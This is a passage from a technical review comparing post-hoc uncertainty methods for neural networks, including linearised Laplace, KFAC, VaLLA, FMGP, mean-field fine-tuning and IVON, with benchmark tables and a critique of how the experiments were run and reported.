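| Last-layer LLA with KFAC | 94.4% | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.202 | 0.933 |
| Full-network LLA, diagonal | 92.9% | 0.480 | 0.843 | 0.195 | 0.923 |
| Full-network LLA, KFAC | 89.8% | 0.579 | 1.174 | 0.193 | 0.917 |
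| Gaussian process form, 500 training images | 94.4% | 0.221 | 0.403 | 0.403 | 0.936 |
| SNGP | 93.8% | 0.022 | 0.229 | 0.229 | 0.940 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 94.4% | 0.016 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.929 |
| ELLA | 94.4% | 0.007 | 0.187 | 0.187 | 0.924 |
| Sampled LLA | 94.4% | 0.015 | 0.185 | 0.185 | 0.944 |
| VaLLA | 94.4% | 0.009 | 0.183 | 0.188 | 0.960 |

The later of the two NLL columns probably reuses figures from the earlier one, because eight of the eleven values agree to the third decimal and the same eight methods agree for a ResNet-44. Ortega and colleagues had in turn taken seven of their eleven results from Deng and colleagues, including KFAC's 1.174, so that number is a single measurement from 2022 that appears in two papers.

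Only the diagonal, KFAC and VaLLA results changed in 2026. VaLLA's NLL rose to 0.188, although it used 200 inducing points instead of 100. It no longer has the lowest NLL, and the best methods are too close together to rank. Each average covers five random seeds, but these runs repeat only the fitting of the error bars on a single trained network, so they do not help to rank the methods.

### How KFAC could fail so badly

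KFAC's accuracy of 89.8% and ECE of 0.579 imply an average confidence of about 32%. Assigning the true class a probability of 0.32 gives a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 1.14, which is nearly all of KFAC's NLL.

Such low confidence requires very large error bars. If one class's logit is 10 higher than each of the other nine, that class has a probability of 99.96%. In the probit approximation, every logit would need a standard deviation of about 11 to lower that probability to 32%.

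Dropping the correlations between layers can inflate the variance this much in a deep network. It almost doubled the output variance of the two-weight network. In a chain of $L$ single-weight layers, it makes the variance about $L$ times too large if the data determine the output well. The ResNet results follow this pattern, although ResNets are not simple chains. KFAC's NLL rose from 0.852 for the ResNet-20 to 1.174 for the ResNet-56, while the plain network's NLL fell from 0.282 to 0.252.

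A smaller prior variance can compensate for KFAC's error. In the two-weight network, lowering it from 1 to 0.09 gives exactly the right output variance of $0.190x^2$. However, the variance of $v-w$, which the data do not constrain, is then 0.095 instead of 2. Tuning the prior variance on familiar data can thus hide the error there but leave the error bars much too narrow elsewhere. This would fit the 2026 results, in which KFAC has a good NLL but detects house numbers slightly worse than the plain network does.

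The failure must therefore come mainly from the tuning. As the prior variance approaches zero, every Laplace method's predictions approach those of the plain network, so choosing that variance on validation data should have kept KFAC's NLL near or below 0.252. The tuning by Deng and colleagues may have failed because the marginal likelihood formula is unreliable for networks with normalisation layers. A software fault is also possible.

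Deng and colleagues found that KFAC came very close to exact linearised Laplace on a toy regression problem, using 16 data points and a network with three hidden layers, but this evidently does not guarantee a close match on a deep classifier.

*Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) reports a better-controlled comparison, though only for the last layer. Every version used the widest prior that kept average confidence on validation data above 94%, a rule that would have excluded a model with 32% confidence. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a full covariance combined with sampled softmax probabilities had the best NLL, but the margin was small and the error bars overlapped. A diagonal covariance combined with the probit approximation had the worst accuracy and Brier score.

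### Unequal tuning and a missing baseline

ELLA and VaLLA had the advantage of early stopping, which the standard Laplace methods did not use. Both used a validation set made by randomly cropping 5,000 training images. The network makes more mistakes on cropped images, so using them for early stopping tends to produce wider error bars than using the original images would. The width therefore depends partly on how severely the images are cropped. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Bayesian Deep Learning* later found that ELLA's results on ImageNet depended heavily on this choice.

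VaLLA also had a lower NLL than the other methods on CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of corruption. This result matters more in practice than the one on clean images, but VaLLA and ELLA again had an advantage because they had been tuned on altered images from the cropped validation set, while the marginal likelihood used only the training data.

None of these comparisons includes the plain network with temperature scaling, which corrects overconfidence. The ResNet-56 is overconfident on familiar images, with an accuracy of 94.4% and an average confidence of about 98%. Temperature scaling alone could produce much of the improvement in NLL from 0.252 to about 0.185, as the language-model tests by Kuśmierczyk and colleagues suggest.

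Temperature scaling is less likely to explain VaLLA's better detection of unfamiliar images. *Learnable Uncertainty under Laplace Approximations* (2020) applied it to classifiers of digits and house numbers, and the detection scores changed by at most 0.1 points out of 100. When the digit classifier was shown pictures of clothing, the plain network scored 98.3, the temperature-scaled network 98.4 and last-layer Laplace 99.1. VaLLA's AUROC of 0.960 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.924 for the plain network, is therefore better evidence for the method than its NLL.

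### Digits and clothing

The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST tests used networks with two layers of 200 units each. Each dataset provided the unfamiliar data for networks trained on the other, and the uncertainty score was predictive entropy. The table shows the 2024 results.

| Method | MNIST NLL | MNIST OOD AUROC | Fashion accuracy | Fashion NLL | Fashion OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network alone | 0.076 | 0.905 | 86.6% | 0.373 | 0.874 |
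| Last-layer LLA | 0.081 | 0.909 | 86.6% | 0.373 | 0.882 |
| ELLA | 0.076 | 0.905 | 86.6% | 0.373 | 0.874 |
| Full-network LLA, diagonal | 0.143 | 0.922 | 86.2% | 0.397 | 0.914 |
| Full-network LLA, KFAC | 0.094 | 0.949 | 86.5% | 0.377 | 0.932 |
| Sampled LLA | 0.087 | 0.954 | – | – | – |
| VaLLA, 200 inducing points | 0.075 | 0.921 | 87.6% | 0.332 | 0.933 |

On MNIST, KFAC and sampled LLA detect images of clothing much better than VaLLA does, but they raise the NLL on digits. The plain network is already well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.008, so extra uncertainty about digits can only make its probabilities worse. VaLLA tunes its error bars on familiar data and leaves them narrow. ELLA's error bars are so narrow that its scores are the same as the plain network's.

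These numbers do not show which method ranks inputs better, because each method makes a different trade-off between NLL and AUROC. A fairer test would vary each method's prior variance and compare AUROCs at the same NLL.

The 2026 results agree on MNIST, where VaLLA had the same AUROC as the plain network (0.919) and KFAC reached 0.971. On Fashion-MNIST, VaLLA had the highest AUROC at 0.937, compared with 0.909 for KFAC and 0.846 for the plain network. That lead depends on the uncertainty score, because VaLLA and KFAC tied at 0.970 when Bergna and colleagues used mutual information instead of entropy.

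VaLLA appears to avoid the trade-off on Fashion-MNIST, where it has the lowest NLL and the highest AUROC. The lower NLL likely comes from accuracy, which rose by one percentage point, or 100 of the 10,000 test images. Better calibration does not explain it, since VaLLA's ECE was 0.013, worse than the plain network's 0.009.

That gain is surprising because the method keeps the network's outputs. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Bayesian Deep Learning* attributes it to the extended probit formula, an approximation that turns logits into probabilities and can change the predicted class. In the earlier example with logits of 3.0 and 2.5, the formula gives the first class a probability of 24%. Averaging the softmax over the Gaussian exactly gives it about 56%, which would leave the predicted class unchanged.

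VaLLA also uses this approximation during fitting, when it has access to the training labels, so it can learn to assign a high variance to a logit that the network tends to overestimate. In effect, this trains the classifier a little more. The accuracy gain is real and recurred in 2026 (85.9% to 86.7%), but it is not evidence of better uncertainty estimates. A test with sampled softmax probabilities would show how much of the improvement remains.

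### Regression

The regression tests predicted flight delays (Airline), the release years of songs (Year) and taxi fares (Taxi), using networks with three hidden layers of 200 units. Besides NLL, they report two other scores, both lower for better predictions:

- **CRPS**, the continuous ranked probability score, generalises the absolute error to predicted distributions.
- **CQM**, the centred quantile metric, is the average gap between the stated and actual coverage of prediction intervals. If 60% of the true values fall inside the 50% intervals, the gap at that level is 0.10.

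| Dataset | Method | NLL, 2024 | CRPS, 2024 | CQM, 2024 | NLL, 2026 | CRPS, 2026 | CQM, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Network alone | 5.087 | 18.436 | 0.158 | 5.121 | 18.695 | 0.148 |
| Airline | KFAC | 5.097 | 18.317 | 0.144 | 5.127 | 18.631 | 0.142 |
| Airline | VaLLA 200 | 4.918 | 18.615 | 0.107 | 4.965 | 18.788 | 0.098 |
| Year | Network alone | 3.674 | 5.056 | 0.164 | 3.673 | 5.023 | 0.134 |
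| Year | KFAC | 3.650 | 4.955 | 0.121 | 3.648 | 4.915 | 0.086 |
| Year | VaLLA 200 | 3.493 | 5.026 | 0.076 | 3.485 | 4.970 | 0.041 |
| Taxi | Network alone | 3.763 | 3.753 | 0.227 | 3.775 | 3.755 | 0.211 |
| Taxi | KFAC | 3.705 | 3.977 | 0.270 | 3.706 | 3.986 | 0.256 |
| Taxi | VaLLA 200 | 3.280 | 3.993 | 0.188 | 3.232 | 3.979 | 0.142 |

VaLLA has the best NLL and CQM of these methods on every dataset in both years. The plain network's values differ between the years, so the experiments appear to have been rerun. In 2026, VaLLA also has a lower NLL than an ensemble on all three datasets. The ensemble's reported CQM values are unusable because they are above 0.9, and CQM cannot exceed 0.5.

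VaLLA's CRPS is worse than the plain network's on Airline and Taxi, and slightly better on Year. NLL and CRPS can disagree because NLL penalises large misses far more heavily. If we double a Gaussian's standard deviation from 1 to 2, the NLL falls by 12.8 for a prediction that is off by 6, and rises by 0.69 for one that is exactly right. The CRPS falls by 0.56 for the first prediction and rises by 0.23 for the second. Doubling the standard deviation for one such miss and 18 exact predictions therefore still lowers the total NLL, but it lowers the total CRPS only if there are at most two exact predictions per miss.

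The improvement in NLL probably has little to do with lack of data. For linearised Laplace with $P$ weights, $N$ training points and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the average epistemic variance at the training inputs satisfies

$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N J(x_n)\,\Sigma\,J(x_n)^\top\le\frac{P}{N}\,\sigma^2.$$

The Taxi network has about 82,600 weights and was trained on 2.44 million trips, so exact linearised Laplace would add at most 3.4% to the noise variance on average. An increase that small is unlikely to reduce NLL by 0.48.

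A more plausible explanation is that fares are harder to predict for some trips than for others. The plain network assumes the same noise for every trip, while VaLLA's objective can widen the error bars where the training errors are large. This makes the predictions more useful, but a network trained to predict each trip's noise level along with its fare might do as well, and neither comparison includes one.

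### Fidelity on a toy problem

On a one-dimensional problem, where exact linearised Laplace is practical, Ortega and colleagues compared it with two approximations, VaLLA and ELLA. Both used the prior variance and noise that were optimal for the exact method, with 5, 10 and 20 inducing points for VaLLA and the same numbers of random training points for ELLA. VaLLA's error bars were too wide and ELLA's too narrow, but both improved with more points. VaLLA needed fewer points than ELLA to come close to the exact result, partly because it could move its inducing points from one cluster of data to another.

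When VaLLA tuned its own prior variance without early stopping, the error bars no longer widened in the gap between the clusters, where a user would most need them to. Stopping when the validation NLL began to worsen restored the wider error bars. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Bayesian Deep Learning* notes that this works when the prior variance starts out large, because the optimisation then passes through reasonable values before reaching ones that are too small.

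The toy test therefore supports VaLLA's approximation of the covariance for a given prior variance. The benchmark results don't show that VaLLA approximates exact linearised Laplace better than its rivals do, because they come from the version that tunes its own prior, and nobody could compute the exact method for those networks.

### Training and prediction time

In 2024, VaLLA appeared faster to fit on MNIST than ELLA, sampled LLA and last-layer Laplace. But the time for ELLA included trying ten prior variances, and the standard Laplace methods used 40,000 optimisation steps to tune theirs. The 2026 times are very different:

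| Method | Fitting, MNIST | Fitting, ResNet-56 | Prediction, ResNet-56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network alone | – | – | 0.9 s |
| Last-layer LLA with KFAC | 31 s | 62 s | 2.2 s |
| Full-network LLA, KFAC | 130 s | 71 s | 4.1 s |
| ELLA | 822 s | 1,130 s | 91 s |
| Sampled LLA | – | 14,600 s | 2,840 s |
| VaLLA, 200 inducing points | 3,430 s | 26,300 s | 364 s |

VaLLA took more than seven hours to fit on the ResNet-56, about 370 times as long as full-network KFAC. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Bayesian Deep Learning* later also found VaLLA the slowest method to train on CIFAR-10. Early stopping makes the time hard to predict. With the same architecture, 200 inducing points and nearly the same input data size, fitting took 3,430 seconds on MNIST but only 768 on Fashion-MNIST.

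### Which claims survive

The best-supported claim is that VaLLA improves the NLL and interval coverage of a regression network that assumes constant noise. The improvements were similar in both sets of experiments. VaLLA also detected unfamiliar images better than the plain network on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, but on MNIST the improvement was small in 2024 and absent in 2026 when measured by entropy.

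The experiments do not support the claims that VaLLA has the best NLL on CIFAR-10 or that it is faster than ELLA. Its NLL advantage over full-network KFAC on CIFAR-10 shrank from 0.991 to 0.005. For a classifier used only on data similar to its training data, these results give no good reason to choose VaLLA before trying temperature scaling or last-layer Laplace.

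## Learning a new covariance around a fixed network

VaLLA's error bars depend on how each output changes with the weights, and computing this took more than seven hours on a small ResNet. Two other methods avoid this computation and still build on the trained network. A fixed-mean Gaussian process (FMGP) takes its covariance from a kernel that the user chooses, and mean-field fine-tuning learns a separate variance for each weight.

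### How FMGP works

Ortega, Rodriguez-Santana and Hernández-Lobato (2024), in *Fixed-Mean Gaussian Processes for Post-hoc Bayesian Deep Learning*, start from a universal kernel. Weighted sums of such a kernel's functions can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like on a closed, bounded set of inputs. The usual example is the squared-exponential kernel,

$$K(x,x')=\eta\exp\left(-\frac12\sum_j\frac{(x_j-x'_j)^2}{\ell_j}\right),$$

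where $\eta$ is the amplitude and each $\ell_j$ is a length scale that sets how quickly the covariance falls along one input. Because these sums can come arbitrarily close to any continuous network, the network's output can serve as the mean of the process. The rest of the procedure resembles VaLLA:

1. Choose a kernel and place the inducing points, $Z$, at the K-means centres of the training data.
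2. For a small batch of training examples, take the means from the network and compute the variances as $K(x,x)-K(x,Z)\left(A^{-1}+K(Z,Z)\right)^{-1}K(Z,x)$.
3. Score the true labels under these predictions, subtract the KL divergence from the prior, and adjust $A$, $Z$, the kernel's parameters and the noise variance by gradient steps.
4. To predict, run the network once for the mean and use the same formula for the variance.

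None of these steps differentiates the network with respect to its weights, so FMGP works with any architecture and needs no Jacobians. Users can also compute all the network's outputs in advance, which made fitting about 1.5 times faster and prediction about 2.2 times faster on CIFAR-10.

In exchange, the uncertainty now comes from the chosen kernel. To see the effect, we can give the two-weight network a squared-exponential kernel with amplitude and length scale both set to 1, use both training points as inducing points, and choose $A$ by maximizing the ELBO.

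| Input $x$ | Network output | Linearised Laplace variance | FMGP variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 1 (training point) | 2 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 20 | 19 | 1.00 |

FMGP corrects the false certainty at $x=-1$, because that point is far from both training points. But its variance can never exceed the amplitude. If the output is a logit, the mean keeps growing with $x$ while the variance stays at 1, so the confidence tends to 100%. With linearised Laplace, the corrected logit levels off at 7.3. This type of kernel therefore loses the limited protection against overconfidence that Laplace gives far from the data.

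Sums of squared-exponential functions are smooth, so they can only approximate the kinks in a ReLU network, and the KL penalty on the mean grows without limit as the approximation improves. FMGP treats this penalty as a constant and drops it. Its covariance can still be useful, but we can't interpret the mean and covariance together as a close approximation to the posterior of an ordinary Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel.

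### Preventing a zero variance

As with VaLLA, maximising the ELBO around a fixed mean shrinks the variance to zero. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Bayesian Deep Learning* prevents this by adding a second process with the same kernel, inducing points and $A$, but its own mean. The objective is the sum of the two processes' objectives. If the kernel's amplitude shrinks to zero, the second process's mean can't fit the labels, so the total gets worse.

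We can calculate the effect for the two-weight network with its tangent kernel and prior variance $s$. If both processes use the ELBO, the terms that depend on $s$ are

$$-\ln(1+20s)-\frac{12.1}{1+20s}.$$

The logarithm, which comes from both processes, moves the maximum towards a smaller $s$, and the fraction, which comes from the free mean, moves it towards a larger one. The maximum is at $s\approx0.56$, whereas with the fixed mean alone it would be at $s=0$. The output variance at the maximum is $0.18x^2$, close to the $0.19x^2$ that linearised Laplace gives with $s=1$.

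The second process prevents the collapse, but it sets the scale according to how much the labels vary. Doubling both labels would raise $s$ to about 2.4, even if the network fitted the new labels just as well.

A 2026 revision by Ortega and colleagues drops the second process and relies only on VaLLA's replacement objective. They tested this change on the Year dataset of song release dates. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the objective changes from the ELBO to the replacement. The table's last column is the amplitude times the reported share of the prior variance that remained after fitting.

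| $\alpha$ | NLL | CRPS | Learned noise variance | Kernel amplitude | Approximate epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.651 | 4.953 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.632 | 4.931 | 0.69 | 2.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.75 | 3.574 | 4.842 | 0.50 | 15.7 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 3.509 | 4.750 | 0.00 | 13.7 | 0.73 |

The noise and epistemic variances add up to between 0.71 and 0.73 in every row, so changing the objective hardly changed the total uncertainty. But it moved all of that uncertainty from noise to lack of data. This attribution can't be right, because the sound of a song doesn't determine its exact year, so some noise would remain however many songs we collected.

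As with VaLLA, the better scores probably come from letting the error bar vary between examples. This is useful for prediction, but a user who reads FMGP's epistemic variance as a reason to collect more data would be misled on this dataset.

### Mean-field fine-tuning

Mean-field fine-tuning keeps the uncertainty in the weights. In *BayesAdapter*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2020) give each weight an independent Gaussian whose mean starts at the trained value, then maximise the ELBO for a few more passes through the data (12 on CIFAR-10 and four on ImageNet). They sample the weights separately for each training image, which reduced gradient variance more than 100-fold in a single-layer test.

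*BayesAdapter* updates the means along with the variances, although Ortega and colleagues describe the means as fixed. The method therefore doesn't preserve the network exactly, and it can improve the predictions as well as add error bars.

In the two-weight example, the ELBO is highest when each weight has a variance of 1/11, and the average slope falls from 2 to 1.91. The diagonal Laplace shortcut gives the same variances, so the error bars are again too wide for the output and too narrow for $v-w$. Optimising the variances does not restore the correlations that the mean-field family leaves out.

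Short fine-tuning adds another problem. For $N$ training examples, a learning rate $r$ and a weight with standard deviation $e^\psi$, the prior raises $\psi$ by at most $r/N$ per step. With 12 passes, a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 128, the total increase is at most

$$\frac{12N}{128}\times\frac{0.1}{N}\approx0.009,$$

or about 1% of the standard deviation. Momentum of 0.9 would raise this to roughly 10%, and a higher learning rate for the variances would also help. These are illustrative settings, but they show that a weight on which the data are silent can stay close to its arbitrary starting variance. Users should try several starting values and check whether the error bars on unfamiliar inputs change.

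Deng and colleagues nevertheless found clear gains on familiar images. On CIFAR-10, with a larger network than the ResNets in the VaLLA tests, fine-tuning lowered the NLL from 0.131 to 0.101 and the ECE from 0.020 to 0.009. An ensemble of five networks did better, with an NLL of 0.087 and an ECE of 0.006. On ImageNet, rejecting the 20% of images with the highest mutual information raised accuracy from 76.5% on all images to 84.8% on the rest. Rejecting images by the plain network's confidence might have worked as well, but they did not report that comparison.

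The method did very poorly at detecting CIFAR-10 images altered to fool the network. When mutual information was used to separate them from normal images, the average precision, a ranking score, was 0.307. With equal numbers of normal and altered images, the lowest possible value is $1-\ln2\approx0.307$, so practically every altered image got a lower uncertainty than every normal one.

Training the model to be uncertain on examples of altered images raised the score to 0.985. This is another version of the stand-in approach from the first section, so it offers little assurance about images altered in other ways.

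### The comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples from the posterior over all the weights and is practical only for small networks. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Bayesian Deep Learning* uses it as the reference for a network with two hidden layers of 50 units, on a one-dimensional regression problem with separate clusters of data.

Linearised Laplace gave error bars that were too wide between the clusters, while mean-field fine-tuning made them too narrow, as we would expect from a method that drops correlations. FMGP's error bars were close to the reference. An ordinary Gaussian process with the same type of kernel had similar variances, but its mean drifted back towards zero in one of the gaps, while FMGP kept the network's prediction.

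This result is limited evidence for FMGP because the comparison relies on plots of one small dataset. In that dataset, distance along a single axis is a sensible measure of how unfamiliar an input is, so a squared-exponential kernel suits the problem well. The method doesn't guarantee that the kernel will suit images with thousands of pixels as well.

This is also weak evidence that linearised Laplace generally gives uncertainty estimates that are too wide, because its prior variance and noise came from the marginal likelihood, which can set the scale badly. In the earlier test by Foong and colleagues, its uncertainty widened between clusters of data much as that of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did.

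The 2026 revision repeats the comparison on data whose noise varies with the input. Linearised Laplace again gave error bars that were too wide in the gap. FMGP followed the changing noise. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo could not, because its model assumed constant noise, so it is a poor reference for the total width of the error bars on this dataset.

### Regression and black-box models

FMGP had the best NLL, CRPS and interval coverage on the three large regression datasets from the VaLLA tests. VaLLA had improved NLL there but sometimes worsened CRPS, so FMGP's improvement in all three scores is an advance. The comparison again lacks a network trained to predict its own noise level. Results on the Year dataset suggest that such a network would be the most relevant competitor.

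FMGP also did well at predicting the dipole moments of small molecules. The molecules are represented as graphs, which have no obvious distance between them, so the kernel used features from inside the network. Its NLL was −1.85, compared with −1.80 for ELLA, −1.78 for last-layer Laplace and −1.76 for the plain network. The differences in CRPS were only about 2%.

Since FMGP doesn't need the network's weights, Ortega and colleagues could also apply it to CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with written descriptions. They used only CLIP's scores and image features.

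| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP alone | 88.7% | 0.351 | 0.011 |
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP with FMGP | 89.1% | 0.339 | 0.039 |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP alone | 61.7% | 1.426 | 0.026 |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP with FMGP | 63.4% | 1.375 | 0.107 |

Calibration became three to four times worse, even though NLL improved. Accuracy also rose, which suggests that FMGP is partly acting as a small extra classifier. CLIP had not been trained to classify these datasets, while FMGP was fitted using their labels. As with VaLLA on clothing images, the variances can change the predicted class through the extended probit formula. The lower NLL is therefore poor evidence of better uncertainty estimates.

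### CIFAR-10: good probabilities but poor detection

For image classifiers, Ortega and colleagues use a kernel with three factors:

$$K\big((x,c),(x',c')\big)=B_{c,c'}\;K_{\text{SE}}(x,x')\left(\psi(x)^\top\psi(x')+\delta_{x=x'}\right).$$

The matrix $B$ describes how the uncertainty of one class's logit relates to that of another. $K_{\text{SE}}$ is the squared-exponential kernel on the pixels, and $\psi(x)$ contains the features that enter the network's last layer. The term $\delta$ is 1 if the two images are the same and 0 otherwise.

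On CIFAR-10, FMGP was among the best methods for NLL and Brier score, together with mean-field fine-tuning, VaLLA and ELLA. It also did well on corrupted images, with the lowest NLL of all the methods at the highest severity (about 1.78, compared with about 2.65 for the plain ResNet-56). Mean-field fine-tuning was best at the four milder levels.

But FMGP was poor at separating CIFAR-10 photographs from SVHN house numbers. Mean-field fine-tuning, ELLA, VaLLA and SNGP all had a higher OOD AUROC. The researchers attribute this to the kernel, and its formula shows how it could cause the poor separation.

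Before fitting, the variance of class $c$'s logit is $\eta B_{c,c}\left(\|\psi(x)\|^2+1\right)$, which depends on the image only through the length of its feature vector. Suppose $\eta B_{c,c}=1$. A familiar photograph with a squared feature length of 9 has a prior variance of 10, which falls to 4 if the training data reduce it by 60%. An unfamiliar image with weak features and a squared length of 2 starts with a variance of 3, so it gets the narrower error bar even if the data don't reduce its variance.

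The pixel factor may not help much either. By this measure of distance, shifting a photograph by a few pixels can change it more than replacing one smooth background with another. The test used predictive entropy, which also depends on the logits, so these weaknesses are possible but unmeasured causes.

As a side effect, the term $\delta$ adds $\eta B_{c,c}$ to the variance of every image that isn't an inducing point. For fixed kernel parameters, more training data can't reduce this added variance, so it behaves like noise, although the method counts it as uncertainty about the function.

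### ImageNet

FMGP's computational advantage is clearest on ImageNet, where VaLLA and even last-layer Laplace need too much memory. FMGP can work with as few as 20 inducing points, even though each point is assigned to one class and ImageNet has 1,000 classes. The table shows results for five pretrained ResNets with between 12 and 60 million weights.

| Network | Method | NLL | ECE | Fitting time | Test time |
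|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Network alone | 1.247 | 0.026 | – | 8 min |
| ResNet-18 | ELLA | 1.248 | 0.025 | 2.2 h | 13 min |
| ResNet-18 | FMGP | 1.248 | 0.015 | 5.1 h | 12 min |
| ResNet-18 | Mean-field fine-tuning | 1.242 | 0.040 | 21.1 h | 629 min |
| ResNet-34 | Network alone | 1.081 | 0.035 | – | 8 min |
| ResNet-34 | ELLA | 1.082 | 0.034 | 3.3 h | 18 min |
| ResNet-34 | FMGP | 1.077 | 0.016 | 5.4 h | 14 min |
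| ResNet-50 | Network alone | 0.962 | 0.037 | – | 8 min |
| ResNet-50 | ELLA | 0.962 | 0.036 | 8.3 h | 33 min |
| ResNet-50 | FMGP | 0.958 | 0.018 | 7.1 h | 18 min |
| ResNet-101 | Network alone | 0.912 | 0.049 | – | 8 min |
| ResNet-101 | ELLA | 0.913 | 0.048 | 12.4 h | 47 min |
| ResNet-101 | FMGP | 0.900 | 0.030 | 7.4 h | 19 min |
| ResNet-152 | Network alone | 0.876 | 0.050 | – | 11 min |
| ResNet-152 | ELLA | 0.877 | 0.048 | 18.9 h | 65 min |
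| ResNet-152 | FMGP | 0.865 | 0.024 | 8.3 h | 21 min |

FMGP's fitting time grows slowly with the size of the network, because only the forward pass gets longer. ELLA is faster to fit on the two smallest networks but takes more than twice as long as FMGP on the largest. Mean-field fine-tuning is by far the slowest at prediction time, because it runs the network with many random draws of the weights. Using a single draw would be faster but less accurate. Deng and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet rose from below 74% with one draw to above 76% with 20.

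The predictive gains are smaller than the speed advantage. FMGP roughly halves the ECE of most of the networks, but it lowers the NLL by at most 0.012 and slightly raises it for ResNet-18. On that network, mean-field fine-tuning has the best NLL but the worst ECE.

FMGP's lead over ELLA is also doubtful. In ELLA's original test on a ResNet-50, its NLL was lower than FMGP's in this table, and its ECE was the same. Ortega and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the random cropping of ELLA's validation images, which newer software does differently. In their run, ELLA barely changed the network's predictions. Mean-field fine-tuning also did better in its own paper, with an NLL of 0.930 and an ECE of 0.029 on a ResNet-50. The table therefore doesn't establish that FMGP gives the best probabilities on ImageNet.

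It is also unclear which version of FMGP the table describes. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Bayesian Deep Learning* presents the objective with two processes, and the 2026 revision presents the one without the second process, yet their ImageNet results are identical, including the fitting times.

The comparison again leaves out temperature scaling, which is especially relevant here. If all logits have the same variance $k$ on every image, the extended probit formula divides them all by $\sqrt{1+\pi k/8}$, which is exactly temperature scaling. A variance of 1, for example, is equivalent to a temperature of 1.18. FMGP could therefore have reduced the ECE without learning which images are uncertain. To rule this out, we would need to compare FMGP with a single temperature fitted to the same data and test it on unfamiliar images, which the ImageNet experiment did not include.

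### Distance from the data and uncertainty about the network

A kernel on the inputs measures how far an input is from the training data, under a chosen notion of distance. This distance is useful, and Laplace can miss it, as $x=-1$ shows, but it isn't information about the network. Suppose two networks agree at the training points 1 and 2, but one predicts 20 at $x=10$ and the other predicts 200. With the kernel parameters from the earlier example, FMGP gives both predictions a variance of 1. Linearised Laplace would usually give them different variances, because the networks' outputs respond differently to changes in the weights.

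When FMGP learns its kernel parameters with the replacement objective, the network's training errors affect the error bars, so the method can learn where the network tends to be wrong on data similar to the training set. It still can't detect errors in regions with no labels, where the width of the error bars depends on how the kernel extrapolates.

A kernel built on the network's features better reflects what the network has learned, but it can't separate images that the network treats alike, such as the aeroplane and the dog in the earlier example. A kernel on the pixels can separate them, but it doesn't distinguish the pixel differences that matter from those that don't. The house-number test suggests that multiplying the two kernels does not solve the problem.

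The surrogate-kernel experiments suggested that the tangent kernel is not the best choice for detection either, but FMGP, with its image kernel, did worse than VaLLA. The kernel should give high similarity to inputs on which the network is likely to make similar errors, and a good NLL on familiar data doesn't show that it does.

FMGP is most promising for regression with a modest number of meaningful inputs, where users can judge whether the distances between inputs make sense. Before relying on it, they should test it on inputs that fall in gaps in the training data and compare it with a simple baseline that widens the error bar with the distance to the nearest training point.

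## Variational training from the start, compared with Laplace

Mean-field fine-tuning starts from weights found by ordinary training. Variational methods can also replace ordinary training and adjust a distribution over the weights from the first step, so the uncertainty influences which weights training finds. Laplace's uncertainty estimates can't influence the weights in this way because they are computed after training.

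### How a network learns a distribution

Most methods use a mean-field Gaussian, which gives each weight its own mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ and so doubles the number of values to learn. The standard method is Bayes by Backprop, which Blundell and colleagues introduced in 2015. Each training step has three parts:

1. Draw a standard Gaussian random number $\epsilon$ for each weight and set $\theta=m+\sigma\epsilon$.
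2. Run the network with these weights on a batch of examples and compute the gradient of the loss.
3. Use the gradient to adjust both $m$ and $\sigma$, after adding the KL divergence from the prior to the loss.

The random draws make the gradients noisy. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) lists this noise among the reasons researchers have given for the poor results of variational methods on large networks.

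Their own method, Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON), fits the same kind of Gaussian but calculates $\sigma$ from the curvature of the loss. For each weight, it computes the gradient $\hat g$ of the average loss at a random draw $\theta$ and estimates the curvature as

$$\hat h=\hat g\,\frac{\theta-m}{\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose the minimum is at $m$, the curvature is 4 and $\sigma=0.1$. The gradient one standard deviation from $m$ is 0.4, so the curvature estimate there is $0.4\times0.1/0.01=4$. The estimate is 16 at two standard deviations and zero at $m$. The average over many draws is 4.

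Because single estimates vary a lot, IVON keeps a slow running average $h$ of them, with a correction that keeps the variance positive. It moves $m$ against the gradient, taking smaller steps where $h$ is large, and sets $\sigma^2=1/(N(h+\delta))$, where $N$ is the number of training examples and $\delta$ is the weight decay. This is the formula for a diagonal Laplace variance, with $Nh$ as the curvature from the data and $N\delta$ as the prior precision. Each step needs only one gradient, so training takes about as long as with Adam, a standard optimiser.

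Because the average changes slowly, the starting value of $h$ can still affect it at the end of training. Shen and colleagues suggest multiplying each new estimate by 0.00005 in the average and starting $h$ between 0.01 and 1. Suppose a network weight has no effect on the training loss, $h$ starts at 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0.0002. After 200 passes through 50,000 images in batches of 128, $h$ has fallen only to 0.002. The weight's standard deviation is then about 30% of the prior's, which could make error bars on unfamiliar inputs too narrow.

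### Curvature at one point and over a region

Laplace uses the curvature at one point, while a variational Gaussian reflects the average curvature over the region it covers. IVON estimates this average from random draws of the weights.

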